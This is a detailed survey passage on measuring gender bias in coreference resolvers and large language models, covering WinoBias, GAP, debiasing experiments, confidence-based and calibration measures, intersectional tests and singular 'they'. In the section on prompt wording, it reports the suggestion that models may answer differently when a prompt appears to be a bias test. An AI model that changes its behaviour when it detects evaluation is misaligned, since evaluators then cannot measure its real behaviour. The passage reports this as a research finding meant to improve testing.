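All four resolvers do better on masculine pronouns on both tests, but the most biased resolver differs between the tests. BERT-base has the best ratio on GAP and the worst on Counter-GAP. The GAP ratios are too close together to rank the resolvers reliably, whereas Counter-GAP compares versions of the same passage. ΔI is useful for a resolver like BERT-large, whose ΔI is significant even though the half-point difference between its two accuracies is not.

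The effects are small. SpanBERT-large's ΔI of 1.5 points corresponds to a net 15 of the 1,002 groups. The larger models have a lower ΔI, but they also give fewer inconsistent answers of any kind. ΔI is about a fifth of I_across in all four resolvers, so the larger models' lower ΔI may only reflect greater overall consistency.

### Retraining on swapped text

In their training experiments, Zhao and colleagues made three changes. They anonymized the names in OntoNotes, added a gender-swapped copy of the corpus to the training text, and replaced the word vectors with "debiased" ones. Debiasing starts by estimating a gender direction g, which captures the typical difference between words such as "she" and "he". It then removes that component from the vector w of each word that should be neutral:

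w′ = w − (w · g)g

where g has length 1. The vector for "programmer" is then no closer to "he" than to "she" along that direction. For the feature-based resolver, which uses a noun list instead, they made the masculine and feminine counts of each noun equal.

The neural resolver's results on the development set were:

| Changes | OntoNotes F1 | Harder WinoBias sentences, pro / anti F1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
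| None | 67.7% | 76.0% / 49.4% | 26.6 points |
| Anonymized names | 66.4% | 73.5% / 51.2% | 22.3 |
| Anonymized names, debiased vectors | 66.5% | 67.2% / 59.3% | 7.9 |
| Anonymized names, swapped copy | 66.2% | 65.1% / 59.2% | 5.9 |
| All three | 66.3% | 63.9% / 62.8% | 1.1 |

(The published table gives the second gap as 21.3, which does not match the scores beside it.)

On the test set, all three changes together cut the gap from 27.2 points to 2.1 and lowered F1 on OntoNotes from 67.2% to 66.5%. On the easier sentences, which can be resolved using grammar, the gap fell from 11.3 points to 0.4.

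The resolver's average F1 on the harder test sentences was 61.3% both before and after the changes, so higher accuracy cannot explain this result. Its F1 rose on anti-stereotypical sentences by as much as it fell on pro-stereotypical ones. The resolver had stopped relying on the stereotype but had not become better at resolving coreference in these sentences.

The feature-based resolver's bias on the harder development sentences seems to have come mostly from the noun list, whereas the neural resolver's came from both the word vectors and the training corpus. With names anonymized, balancing the list cut the feature-based resolver's gap from 9.1 points to 0.2, while adding the gender-swapped copy of the corpus cut it only to 7.7.

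### Replications and controls

Zhao and colleagues tested the swapped copy and the debiased vectors only with anonymized names. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) tested swapping and anonymization separately in a resolver built on RoBERTa, averaging over ten training runs. On the easier and harder WinoBias sentences combined, the gap was 6.6 points without either change. Anonymizing names alone did not reduce it (7.3 points), while adding swapped text alone cut it to 2.3.

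They then froze the language model and retrained only the resolver's final layer on the original OntoNotes text. The gap in the version trained on swapped text rose from 2.3 to 3.7 points, still well below the 6.1 points of a resolver retrained the same way but never trained on swapped text. The swapped text had therefore changed the language model, not just the final layer.

Adding a gender-swapped copy of the training data enlarges it, balances the pronouns and weakens the link between gender and occupation. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, tested whether the extra text alone could explain the drop in bias. They trained small language models from scratch, adding a swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word, which made the corpus 59% larger. As a control, they duplicated the same number of random sentences instead. The swapped copies clearly reduced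 bias, while the duplicates reduced it only slightly. However, they measured how often a model prefers stereotyped sentences, not how it resolves pronouns.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, came closer to isolating the link with occupations. They returned to a saved checkpoint of a language model, swapped the pronouns in the training documents that followed if they mentioned certain professions, and repeated that part of the training. The gap between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences narrowed in models of two sizes. Nadkarni and colleagues stress that these pronouns are only one cause of the bias.

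The approach also works in Dutch. *Transforming Dutch* (2024) replaced gendered pronouns in a resolver's training text with gender-neutral ones, which narrowed the accuracy gap between gendered and gender-neutral pronouns. Removing the pronouns' word forms from the training text did not help.

These experiments are strong evidence that training text is a cause of the stereotype gap, since changing the text changes the gap. They provide less evidence about the accuracy gap that the bias ratio measures, because WinoBias and similar tests compare accuracy on sentences that fit gender stereotypes with accuracy on sentences that go against them.

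### Whether a fix carries over to other tests

A resolver can pass one test after retraining and do worse on another. Dawkins retrained the 2018 successor to the neural resolver and tested it on both WinoBias and SoWinoBias, whose sentences contain no gendered words:

| Changes | WinoBias gap | SoWinoBias gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 points | 17.4 points |
| Swapped copy | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Debiased vectors | 7.4 | 14.3 |
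| Both | 2.1 | 27.0 |

The combination that nearly closed the gap on WinoBias increased it on SoWinoBias. The increase may partly reflect a general preference for mostly female occupations, but a developer who tested only on WinoBias would still have missed the increase. Using swapped text alone is the only change in the table that reduced both gaps by more than half.

Xie and colleagues asked whether swapped training text also helps on natural passages. They compared two versions, one with anonymized names and one in which masculine and feminine names of similar frequency replaced each other:

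| Resolver | ΔI: original training / anonymized swap / name swap | Masculine lead in accuracy: original training / anonymized swap / name swap |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 4.8 / 2.3 / 1.9 | 3.6 / 1.9 / 0.2 |
| BERT-large | 2.3 / 1.8 / 1.3 | 0.5 / 3.0 / 1.0 |
| SpanBERT-base | 2.5 / 2.5 / 1.3 | 2.3 / 5.1 / 1.0 |
| SpanBERT-large | 1.5 / 1.5 / 0.2 | 1.9 / 0.4 / 0.7 |

Swapping names reduced ΔI in every resolver and raised overall accuracy by 0.8 to 5.5 points. It also narrowed the masculine lead in three of the four resolvers, but in BERT-large the lead rose from 0.5 to 1.0 points. The anonymized version was less reliable and more than doubled the masculine lead in two resolvers, probably because a resolver trained on codes gets no practice with women's names, which it needs for these passages but not for WinoBias.

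Prompts for large language models show a similar pattern. In *DR.GAP*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2025) added a worked example of gender-neutral reasoning to the prompt instead of retraining the model. An example made from WinoBias reduced bias by 49% on WinoBias but only 18% on GAP. An example made from GAP reduced it by 51% on GAP and 36% on WinoBias. Further training can also have little effect. When the same researchers trained Llama 3 on pairs of better and worse answers about gender, its WinoBias gap changed from 44.8 to 43.5 points, no more than the variation between runs.

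### Fine-tuning on GAP

Kocijan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about the ratio, comparing versions of BERT with different training. Fine-tuning on GAP's balanced data raised the trimmed weighted bias ratio from 0.87 to 0.97 (p = 0.024). The same fine-tuning raised the ratio from 0.92 to 1.01 (p = 0.017) in a version first trained on a large collection of Wikipedia passages.

Fine-tuning also raised BERT's F1 from 50.0% to 75.2%, and higher accuracy alone can move the ratio towards 1. If F1 is treated as accuracy, a ratio of 0.87 at an average of 50% means that the feminine error rate is 1.15 times the masculine one. If that multiple stayed the same, raising the average to 75.2% would bring the ratio to about 0.96. Higher accuracy could therefore explain nearly all of the improvement in the ratio, which is not the case for the change on WinoBias.

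Another comparison casts further doubt on gender balance as the explanation. Kocijan and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on the Definite Pronoun Resolution Dataset, where only 27% of the gendered pronouns in the training set are feminine. The ratio rose to 0.96, almost as high as with GAP, though F1 reached only 61.2%. Based on accuracy alone, we would expect a ratio of about 0.92, but the difference is within the margin of error. Training on hard pronouns may matter more than how many of them are feminine.

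Adversarial training, in which a resolver is trained on inputs altered to mislead it, did not significantly change the end-to-end resolver's ratio (p = 0.364). The method is meant to make resolvers more reliable in general rather than fairer, and a test of this size could easily miss a small improvement.

Researchers could test whether gender balance itself raises the ratio by fine-tuning the same model on two equally large sets of GAP snippets, one balanced and one mostly masculine. Kocijan and colleagues did not make that comparison.

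## Gender audits of language models

General language models now handle much of the coreference resolution that once needed a dedicated resolver. Testers have to turn each pronoun into a question because these models do not return clusters of mentions, and the form of the question affects the result. The choice of measure also affects it. On WinoBias, Meta's 2023 LLaMA models were 36 to 40 points more accurate on pro-stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones, but their accuracy on masculine and feminine pronouns differed by at most 4 points.

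### Three ways to pose a pronoun test

Suppose a sentence says that a physician complimented a nurse on "her thoroughness". A tester can use it in three ways:

| Form | What the model receives | What the tester records |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | The sentence, then "The pronoun 'her' refers to the" | The next word, or the probabilities of "nurse" and "physician" |
| Multiple choice | The sentence and a list of possible answers | The option the model picks |
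| Pronoun probability | The sentence up to the pronoun | The probabilities of "his" and "her" |

Direct and multiple-choice questions have right answers, so a tester can compute accuracy for each gender and divide one by the other. Pronoun probabilities can't be scored this way because no pronoun is the correct one. Like the skew measure of de Vassimon Manela and colleagues, they show which gender a model favors, not how well it resolves a pronoun already in the text.

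Two ways of scoring the same answers can disagree. Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?*, put the sentence about the nurse to Falcon-40B, a model from 2023, as a direct question. With "her", the model gave "nurse" a probability of 83.0% and "physician" 1.7%. With "his", it gave them 38.6% and 37.1%. "Nurse" is likelier both times, so a tester who records only the likeliest answer finds no gender difference. But chatbots often choose words at random according to these probabilities. When Falcon chose one of the two words this way, it would choose "nurse" 98% of the time with "her" and 51% of the time with "his".

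Recording only a model's most likely answer can also exaggerate its bias. A model that gives "he" a probability of 55% and "she" 45% in every sentence has a mild preference, but its recorded answer is always "he". Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, found that measures based on choices tended to show more bias than measures based on probabilities in the six open models they tested.

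Designers of multiple-choice tests must also decide which options to offer besides the two occupations. *Different Bias Under Different Criteria* (2024) adds "Unknown", for example when asking who "she" is in "The laborer eats more than the receptionist as she is on a diet". If a model picks "Unknown" more often for "she" than for "he", its feminine accuracy falls even though it has not linked more pronouns to the wrong person. Wang and colleagues add "None of the above" and shuffle the options, since a model may favor an answer because of its position. By their measure of fairness, explained below, the models consistently looked fairer on multiple-choice questions than on direct ones.

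All three forms of the test, like GAP, may be in the training data of recent models. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* raises this concern about WinoBias.

Sabir and Sharma (2025), in *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles*, compared OpenAI's models by the pronoun they favor. Besides the two familiar tests, they used their own set, GenderLexicon, whose sentences end with the pronoun, as in "The chef mentioned that the recipe was crafted by him/her". The masculine pronoun's share was:

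| | WinoBias | Winogender | GenderLexicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 49% | 58% | 54% |
| ChatGPT (2022) | 70% | 88% | 80% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 69% | 71% | 72% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2023) | 75% | 67% | 59% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 66% | 71% | 72% |

All four models favored masculine pronouns more than the annotators did, but the models' ranking depended on the set of sentences. GPT-4 Turbo had the strongest masculine preference on WinoBias and the weakest on the other two sets.

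### The stereotype gap and the gender gap

Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, report two differences in accuracy side by side. One is the stereotype gap, which they call ΔS. The other compares the pronouns:

ΔG = accuracy on masculine pronouns − accuracy on feminine pronouns

ΔG is the closest relative of the bias ratio in this literature. It subtracts where the accuracy ratio divides. If half of the sentences are masculine and A is the overall accuracy, the accuracy ratio is (A − ΔG/2) / (A + ΔG/2), which gives the last column here:

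| Model | Accuracy | ΔS | ΔG | Accuracy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 59.1% | 40.3 | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| LLaMA 13B | 70.5% | 35.7 | −1.5 | 1.02 |
| LLaMA 30B | 71.0% | 36.0 | −4.0 | 1.06 |
| LLaMA 65B | 73.3% | 35.7 | 1.4 | 0.98 |

The largest model has a ratio of 0.98, but it resolves about 91% of pro-stereotypical sentences correctly and only 55% of anti-stereotypical ones. Even if Limisiewicz and colleagues used all 3,160 WinoBias sentences, ΔG, the gap between masculine and feminine pronouns, would have a margin of error of about 3 points, so only the 30B model's lead on feminine pronouns is too large to be easily explained by chance. The stereotype gaps (ΔS) are more than ten times that margin. Making the model nine times larger raised accuracy by 14 points but narrowed ΔS by less than 5.

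Limisiewicz and colleagues then tried to remove the bias from the models' weights. They located it by adding noise to the occupation word, restoring the original values in one layer at a time, and measuring how much of the preference for "he" or "she" came back. The middle-to-upper layers carried much of the stereotype. Their method, DAMA, multiplies weights in roughly the upper third of the layers by a matrix that removes the directions connecting occupations with gendered pronouns. It applies the idea behind Zhao and colleagues' debiased word vectors to the network's weights.

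DAMA cut ΔS by 5 to 9 points, to between 27 and 32, and lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 points. ΔG changed by less than a point in all four models. Because ΔG was small to begin with, these results are a weak test of whether DAMA could close a substantial accuracy gap. They do show that a developer who tracked only ΔG would have missed nearly all of DAMA's effects.

### Scores that include confidence

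Accuracy treats a confident mistake and a near tie alike. Wang and colleagues built a measure, UCerF, that separates them. For a question with k possible answers, they define a model's certainty as

c = (k − 2^H) / (k − 1)

where H is the entropy of the answer probabilities in bits. With two occupations, c is 0 if the model splits its probability evenly and 1 if it puts everything on one of them. They set D = c when the likelier answer is right and D = −c when it is wrong. The score for a pair of sentences that differ only in the pronoun is

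U = 1 − ½ |D_he − D_she|

and UCerF is the average over all pairs. In the example with the nurse, D is 0.90 for "her" and 0.00 for "his", so U is 0.55, although both answers are right.

Wang and colleagues applied this to WinoBias and to SynthBias, a set of 31,756 sentences that GPT-4o wrote and people checked. Results for four of their ten models, on direct questions that have a clear answer, were:

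| Model | WinoBias, accuracy / UCerF | SynthBias, accuracy / UCerF | SynthBias, accuracy × UCerF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B (2024) | 96.8% / 0.92 | 86.4% / 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Mixtral-8x7B (2023) | 92.6% / 0.84 | 85.1% / 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Mistral-7B (2023) | 87.5% / 0.78 | 79.9% / 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Pythia-1B (2023) | 74.6% / 0.81 | 64.5% / 0.82 | 0.53 |

Pythia-1B is the least accurate of the ten models on both sets but the fairest on SynthBias by UCerF. It has low confidence on most sentences, so changing the pronoun cannot change its answer much, and a model that always split its probability evenly would score a perfect 1. Multiplying by accuracy, as Wang and colleagues suggest, puts Pythia-1B last of these four. UCerF also ignores the direction of bias. A model that is more confident with "he" in one sentence and with "she" in the next gets a low score even if the two differences cancel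 exactly, so UCerF does not show which gender the model handles worse overall.

### Calibration by gender

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts predictions into bins by confidence and computes

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

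where n_b is the number of predictions in the bin and n the total. If a model makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, and another 100 at 60% and gets 55 right, its ECE is ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0.05 = 0.125.

*The Confidence Trap* (January 2026) introduces a version by gender. Gender-ECE computes the error separately for the cases where the model predicts a masculine pronoun and those where it predicts a feminine one, then averages the two. The paper applies it to pronoun probabilities on 771 WinoBias sentences. A prediction counts as right if it matches the pronoun that human annotators found more stereotypical. The paper also gives the errors grouped by the annotators' label instead of the model's prediction:

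| Model | ECE when the model predicts "he" / "she" | ECE when annotators chose "he" / "she" | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 0.150 / 0.179 | 0.206 / 0.508 | 68.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.179 / 0.249 | 0.197 / 0.559 | 66.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.438 / 0.156 | 0.067 / 0.895 | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.259 / 0.121 | 0.130 / 0.596 | 63.0% |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.160 / 0.138 | 0.215 / 0.502 | 68.4% |
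| DeepSeek-8B | 0.255 / 0.182 | 0.158 / 0.606 | 64.8% |

Gemma-2-9B seems much worse calibrated on masculine pronouns when cases are grouped by the model's prediction, and much worse on feminine ones when they are grouped by the annotators' label. Both results follow if the model nearly always predicts "he" with about 95% confidence. Annotators chose "he" about half the time, so the model's masculine predictions are right about half the time and their calibration error is near 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45. The model is almost always right where annotators chose "he", which gives an error near 0.05, and almost always wrong where they chose "she", which gives an error near 0.95. The published figures are close to all three values. Grouping by prediction resembles precision and grouping by label resembles recall, so anyone reporting calibration by gender has to say which grouping they used.

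The stereotype counts as the right answer here, so low calibration error is not evidence of fairness. A model that reproduced every stereotype with complete confidence would have an ECE of 0. *The Confidence Trap* applied a standard correction to the models' probabilities, which cut calibration error to about a third. The correction also raised Qwen2.5-7B's agreement with the annotators' stereotypes from 61.1% to 76.4% on the held-out sentences. The paper notes that calibration doesn't remove bias.

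ECE also tends to be inflated in small groups. For DeepSeek-8B, the average ECE was 0.263 in samples of 50 sentences and 0.240 in samples of 500. ECE uses the absolute difference between accuracy and confidence in each bin, so chance differences raise it instead of cancelling out, and these differences are larger in small bins. If a model rarely predicts "she", its feminine ECE is inflated more than its masculine ECE.

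### Gender combined with other identities

A model may treat "she" fairly on average and still do badly when the woman is described as poor, disabled or gay. Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Investigating Intersectional Bias in Large Language Models* by adding demographic markers such as "young", "immigrant" or "transgender" to WinoBias sentences. Their dataset, WinoIdentity, has 245,700 prompts, which combine 1,575 sentences, two pronouns, 25 markers plus a version without one, and three ways of placing the marker.

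They ask a direct question and define coreference confidence as the probability of the right occupation minus that of the wrong one. It is near 1 for a confident right answer and negative for a wrong one. The disparity for an attribute is the highest average confidence among its groups minus the lowest. For age, the groups are young men, young women, old men and old women. With the marker on the person the pronoun refers to, the disparities on sentences that grammar can resolve include:

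| Marker | Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (masculine or feminine only) | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Neutral, such as "relaxed" | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Age | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Rich or poor | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.13 |

Llama 3's gap between the two pronouns is 0.07, but the gap between its best and worst groups reaches 0.38 when the sentence mentions wealth. Pythia is the fairest model in the study but performs worst at the task. In another version of the test that gives the other person a contrasting marker, Mistral's confidence is −0.07 for female mechanics, −0.11 for transgender women and −0.24 for gay women.

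Part of the increase comes from the measure itself, since the gap between the highest and lowest of four groups tends to be larger than the gap between two groups. But this can't be the main reason, because age also has four groups and its disparities are small.

Markers lowered confidence even when they named a privileged group, such as "White" or "cisgender". Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely more on memorized sentences than on reasoning, but there may be a simpler explanation. They measure the probability of the occupation word immediately after "refers to the", and a model given a sentence about "the White nurse" may continue with "White", which lowers the probability of "nurse" even if the model resolves the pronoun correctly. This would also fit their finding that a marker on the other person made little difference when grammar determines the answer. Some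 of the disparity between markers could then reflect how likely a model is to repeat each adjective. Adding the probabilities of "nurse" and "White nurse" would settle the question.

### Frontier models in 2026

The pronoun tests above cover open models and OpenAI's models up to 2024. Audits of newer commercial models have mostly used other tasks. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026), from September, had ten models attribute 40 phrases to a man or a woman and counted how often they went against the phrase's stereotype:

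| Model | Feminine phrases given to a man | Masculine phrases given to a woman | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.1% | 1.3% | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 27.5% | 0.034 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 9.3% | 0.937 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 11.5% | 12.0% | 0.956 |

DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 leaned the same way as Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Mistral Small 4 leaned the same way as Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, showed no significant difference. Ten tests will occasionally produce a p-value below 0.05 by chance. If we divide the threshold by ten to allow for this, only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Small 4 (p = 0.001) remain significant. They lean in opposite directions, which is enough to support the paper's claim that the models differ.

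Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, tested six models in January 2026. They told each one that it had decided to hire a candidate, gave only the candidate's sex, and had it fill in a 100-item personality questionnaire about that person. They measured the difference between women and men in standard deviations and compared it with surveys in which people had described themselves. For emotionality, the results included:

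| | In English | In Korean |
|---|---|---|
| People (United States, South Korea) | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.49 | 2.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.76 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Choi and colleagues caution that rating a stranger and describing oneself are different tasks. The unit also tends to produce large values for models because it divides the difference by the spread of the answers, and answers from 400 runs of one model may vary less than answers from 400 people. Comparisons between models have the same problem, since some models answer more consistently than others.

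Neither study has right and wrong answers, so neither gives a counterpart of the bias ratio for these models.

### Translation and occupation prediction

Some audits of other tasks compare accuracy by gender. Limisiewicz and colleagues modeled ΔS and ΔG on a 2019 analysis of machine translation by Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer. The test in that analysis, WinoMT, has a program translate English sentences from Winogender and WinoBias into languages that mark gender on nouns. If "she" refers to "the doctor" in the English sentence, the Spanish translation should use "la doctora". The translation therefore shows which person the program linked to the pronoun, or at least whether it used the pronoun. Stanovsky and colleagues found gender-biased errors in all six systems they tested.

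Bias in Bios, the set of biographies from which Orgad and Belinkov had a model predict occupations, is further from coreference. The tester compares women and men within each occupation. As described earlier, the correlation for precision changed sign when the test set was balanced. The other measures they computed did not all behave this way:

| Measure | Original set | Balanced by repeating biographies | Balanced by removing biographies |
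|---|---|---|---|
| Recall gaps, total | 2.35 | 2.41 | 2.38 |
| Recall gaps, correlation with share of women | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Precision gaps, total | 1.87 | 2.59 | 3.69 |
| Sufficiency | 1.94 | 0.74 | 9.15 |

Sufficiency measures whether a prediction is equally informative for both genders. When Orgad and Belinkov balanced the test set, the model looked fairer or far less fair by this measure, depending on the balancing method. Recall hardly changed, because it is the share of female nurses, for example, that the model recognizes, and dropping some of them at random doesn't change that share much. Precision is the share of the women the model calls nurses who really are nurses, so it depends on how many women in other occupations are in the set. For the same reason, the accuracy ratio on GAP, which is a ratio of recalls, is preferable to the F1 ratio when two test sets have different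 mixes of snippets.

### How far the measures agree

If all these tests measured the same property, a model's result on pronouns would predict its results on the others. Orgad and Belinkov sort the measures into three groups: those that compare a model's performance using correct answers, those that compare its predictions without correct answers, and "intrinsic" measures, which are based only on its internal representations. About a third of the papers they reviewed used only intrinsic measures, which are easy to compute but have no direct link to harm.

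The best-known intrinsic measure is WEAT, which works on word vectors. For an occupation t, it takes the average similarity to masculine words minus the average similarity to feminine ones:

s(t) = average cos(t, masculine words) − average cos(t, feminine words)

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) adds up the association score s over stereotypically male occupations and subtracts the sum over stereotypically female ones. In 2021, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues made word vectors with many levels of bias and trained coreference resolvers and hate speech detectors on them. They found that WEAT usually did not correlate with the bias of these programs.

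Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the tests of word vectors and the tests of programs using them had often measured different things. One of the earlier word lists tested whether mathematics was closer to masculine words than the arts were, while WinoBias is about jobs. They repeated the analysis with words taken from the program tests, so that WEAT used the WinoBias occupations and "he", "him", "she" and "her". The correlations were now moderate to high for some tests but still weak or absent for others, so a mismatch of topics explains part of the earlier result. Testing word vectors can give some warning of bias in a resolver or detector, but a developer cannot know in advance whether it will for a particular program.

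Tests of finished models do not agree well either. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (May 2026) compares 16 reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. It uses Winogender and StereoSet, which checks whether a model favors stereotypical sentences over anti-stereotypical ones. On Winogender, six models leaned male, four leaned female and six showed no clear bias. On StereoSet, 12 of the 16 favored the gender stereotype, including three of the six with no clear bias on Winogender. The rank correlation between the two tests was 0.38 (p = 0.15). With only 16 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.7, so the tests may be related, but the results rule out substituting one for the other.

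*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) reached a similar result in September with ten tests and ten frontier models. The tests detected bias but did not rank the models in the same order.

### The wording of the task

Some of this disagreement may come from the prompts. Gao and Kreiss measured how much a model's pronouns shift when only the prompt's wording changes. They described a person by a physical attribute, such as long hair or a moustache, and varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it read like a test instruction. One prompt began "The word that immediately comes to mind when I hear", followed by the attribute, and another replaced "word" with "gendered pronoun".

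They measured the shift between two prompts as half the sum of the absolute differences in the shares of "he", "she" and "they". If the shares go from 70%, 20% and 10% to 30%, 20% and 50%, the shift is ½ × (0.40 + 0 + 0.40) = 0.40. The shift is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets of answers have no pronoun in common.

When Gao and Kreiss made small changes to prompts from earlier studies, the measured bias often shifted and sometimes reversed. The average effect was about 0.5 for most of the six models, though Llama-3.1-8B changed much less than the others. Mentioning gender had a stronger effect, around 0.6. The models consistently used "they" more and "he" less when the prompt looked like a test of gender bias. Gao and Kreiss suggest that models may have learned to answer differently when they appear to be tested, and recommend tests that do not look like tests.

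The size of the effect probably overstates the problem for coreference. Asking for a "gendered pronoun" instead of a "word" changes the question as well as its wording, and the prompt doesn't determine which pronoun is correct. A GAP snippet or a clear WinoBias sentence has a correct answer, so a capable model's answers should vary less with the prompt's wording. Testers can measure this variation by running every sentence with several prompt wordings and reporting the range of the resulting ratios.

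## What pronoun gender stands for and which pronouns the ratio omits

The bias ratio compares scores on "she" with scores on "he", but people usually read it as comparing women with men. In English Wikipedia, the gender of a pronoun mostly matches the gender of the person it refers to. The ratio also leaves out people who go by singular "they" or a newer pronoun such as "xe". A resolver can handle "she" almost as well as "he" and still leave nearly every "xe" unlinked.

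### Four kinds of gender

Cao and Daumé III distinguish four things that papers on language software tend to call "gender":

| Kind | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | A class of nouns that determines the form of the words around them | In German, spoons are masculine, forks feminine and knives neuter |
| Lexical | Part of a word's meaning, even if the word refers to nobody in particular | "Son" in "Every son loves his parents" |
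| Referential | The gender that a text expresses for a person it refers to | "She" in "She was born in Warsaw" |
| Social | The roles and traits that a society expects of women and men | Many people who hear "My cousin is a librarian" assume that the cousin is a woman |

GAP sorts its snippets by referential gender, using the pronoun to determine which half each snippet belongs to. The pronoun doesn't always match the person's gender. For example, some men who perform in drag go by "she" on stage and "he" elsewhere, so two snippets about the same performer could end up in different halves. A writer may also use the wrong pronoun for a transgender person. Cao and Daumé III found that only one of 18 coreference papers dealing with both linguistic and social gender distinguished between them.

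Kocijan and colleagues found few mismatches between a pronoun's gender and the person's gender in GAP's test set, although many snippets give too little context to be sure. Mismatches therefore probably have little effect on the published ratios. They warn that researchers would have to solve this problem before building a similar test for German or Russian. In German, "sie" (she) can refer to a man if the text has just called him "die Person", because that noun is feminine, so sorting by pronoun would put him in the feminine half.

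### Removing gender clues

To find out which kinds of gender people and resolvers use, Cao and Daumé III built a dataset called MAP, short for "maybe ambiguous pronoun". Like GAP, it consists of Wikipedia passages with a pronoun and two candidate names, but the candidates may differ in gender. They then removed clues in four ways:

- They replaced "he" and "she" with "they", "xey" or "ze".
- They replaced names with an initial and a random surname.
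- They replaced words such as "sister" with neutral ones such as "sibling".
- They deleted titles such as "Mrs."

Replacing the pronouns clearly lowered the accuracy of human annotators. Replacing names also affected accuracy, but replacing gendered nouns or titles made no significant difference, perhaps because only 49% of the passages contained such nouns and 3% such titles. Five resolvers were less accurate than the annotators but showed much the same pattern.

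Cao and Daumé III attribute the effect of replacing pronouns mainly to social stereotypes, but the experiment does not isolate stereotypes. If one candidate is a man and the other a woman, replacing "she" removes a legitimate clue. Even without names and gendered nouns, another pronoun in the passage can reveal a candidate's gender. Readers may also have stumbled over "xey" and "ze" because they had never seen them. The drop in accuracy is good evidence that people and resolvers use gender, but not that they use it wrongly.

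### Singular "they"

The Winogender sentences about occupations include versions with "they". Rudinger and colleagues found that the rule-based system linked "they" to the occupation in 1% of cases, the feature-based one in 50% and the neural one in 36%. For "he", the figures were 72%, 71% and 87%. The occupation is the right answer in only half the sentences, but the systems often linked "they" to neither person, which is always wrong in this test. Rudinger and colleagues suggest that the systems may have made these errors because "they" can also be plural. The rule-based system checks that pronouns agree in number, which probably explains its 1%.

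Winogender cannot test this explanation directly because its sentences offer no group for "they" to refer to. Baumler and Rudinger (2022), in *Recognition of They/Them as Singular Personal Pronouns in Coreference Resolution*, therefore rewrote sentences from Winogender, WinoBias and two other sets so that one candidate is a group and the other a named person. In "The paramedics tried to help Riley even though they were already dead", "they" has to be Riley. In another version, "someone" takes Riley's place. They made 4,077 templates, filled them with 15 different names and tested five resolvers:

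| Resolver | Accuracy when "they" is a named person | When "they" is "someone" | When "they" is a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Manning, 2016 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 95.6% |
| Hugging Face's version of it | 1.3% | 2.0% | 98.8% |
| End-to-end resolver, 2018 | 0.8% | 41.6% | 98.4% |
| BERT-base | 14.5% | 61.8% | 84.6% |
| SpanBERT-base | 6.7% | 49.0% | 92.4% |

The high scores in the last column mostly reflect a tendency to link "they" to the group. The end-to-end resolver has a bias ratio of 0.93 on GAP, but it almost never links "they" to a named person.

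The likely cause is the training text. Baumler and Rudinger looked at 100 OntoNotes sentences with "they" or "them" and found none in which the pronoun referred to a named individual. With a sample of that size, the true share could be as high as 3%, but even that would give a model few examples to learn from. Baumler and Rudinger suspect that the BERT models did better because their training data included this use of "they" from Wikipedia.

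Recent language models are much better at telling the uses of "they" apart. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) had 73 people and more than 40 model configurations classify uses of "they" in 174 Reddit comments as plural, generic (as in "any expert worth their salt") or referring to one specific person. Kimi K3 with web search got 94.5% right. The best person scored 95.7%, on a subset of the comments, and a majority vote of the participants recruited for their knowledge of English or linguistics scored 86.2%. Kimi K3 made no mistakes on plural uses and did worst on uses that referred to a specific person. But the study didn't test whether models could identify whom "they" referred to, and it left out fully ambiguous comments.

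Models also make mistakes with "they" when rewriting text. In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite 640 short texts in a journalistic or humorous style. Gemini turned a single journalist referred to as "they" into several journalists, and a neighbor called Mr. Jackson into "the Jacksons". More often, the models replaced "they" with "he" or "she". The models gave people the wrong gender in under 5% of cases when the original used "he" or "she", but considerably more often when it used "they" or no pronoun.

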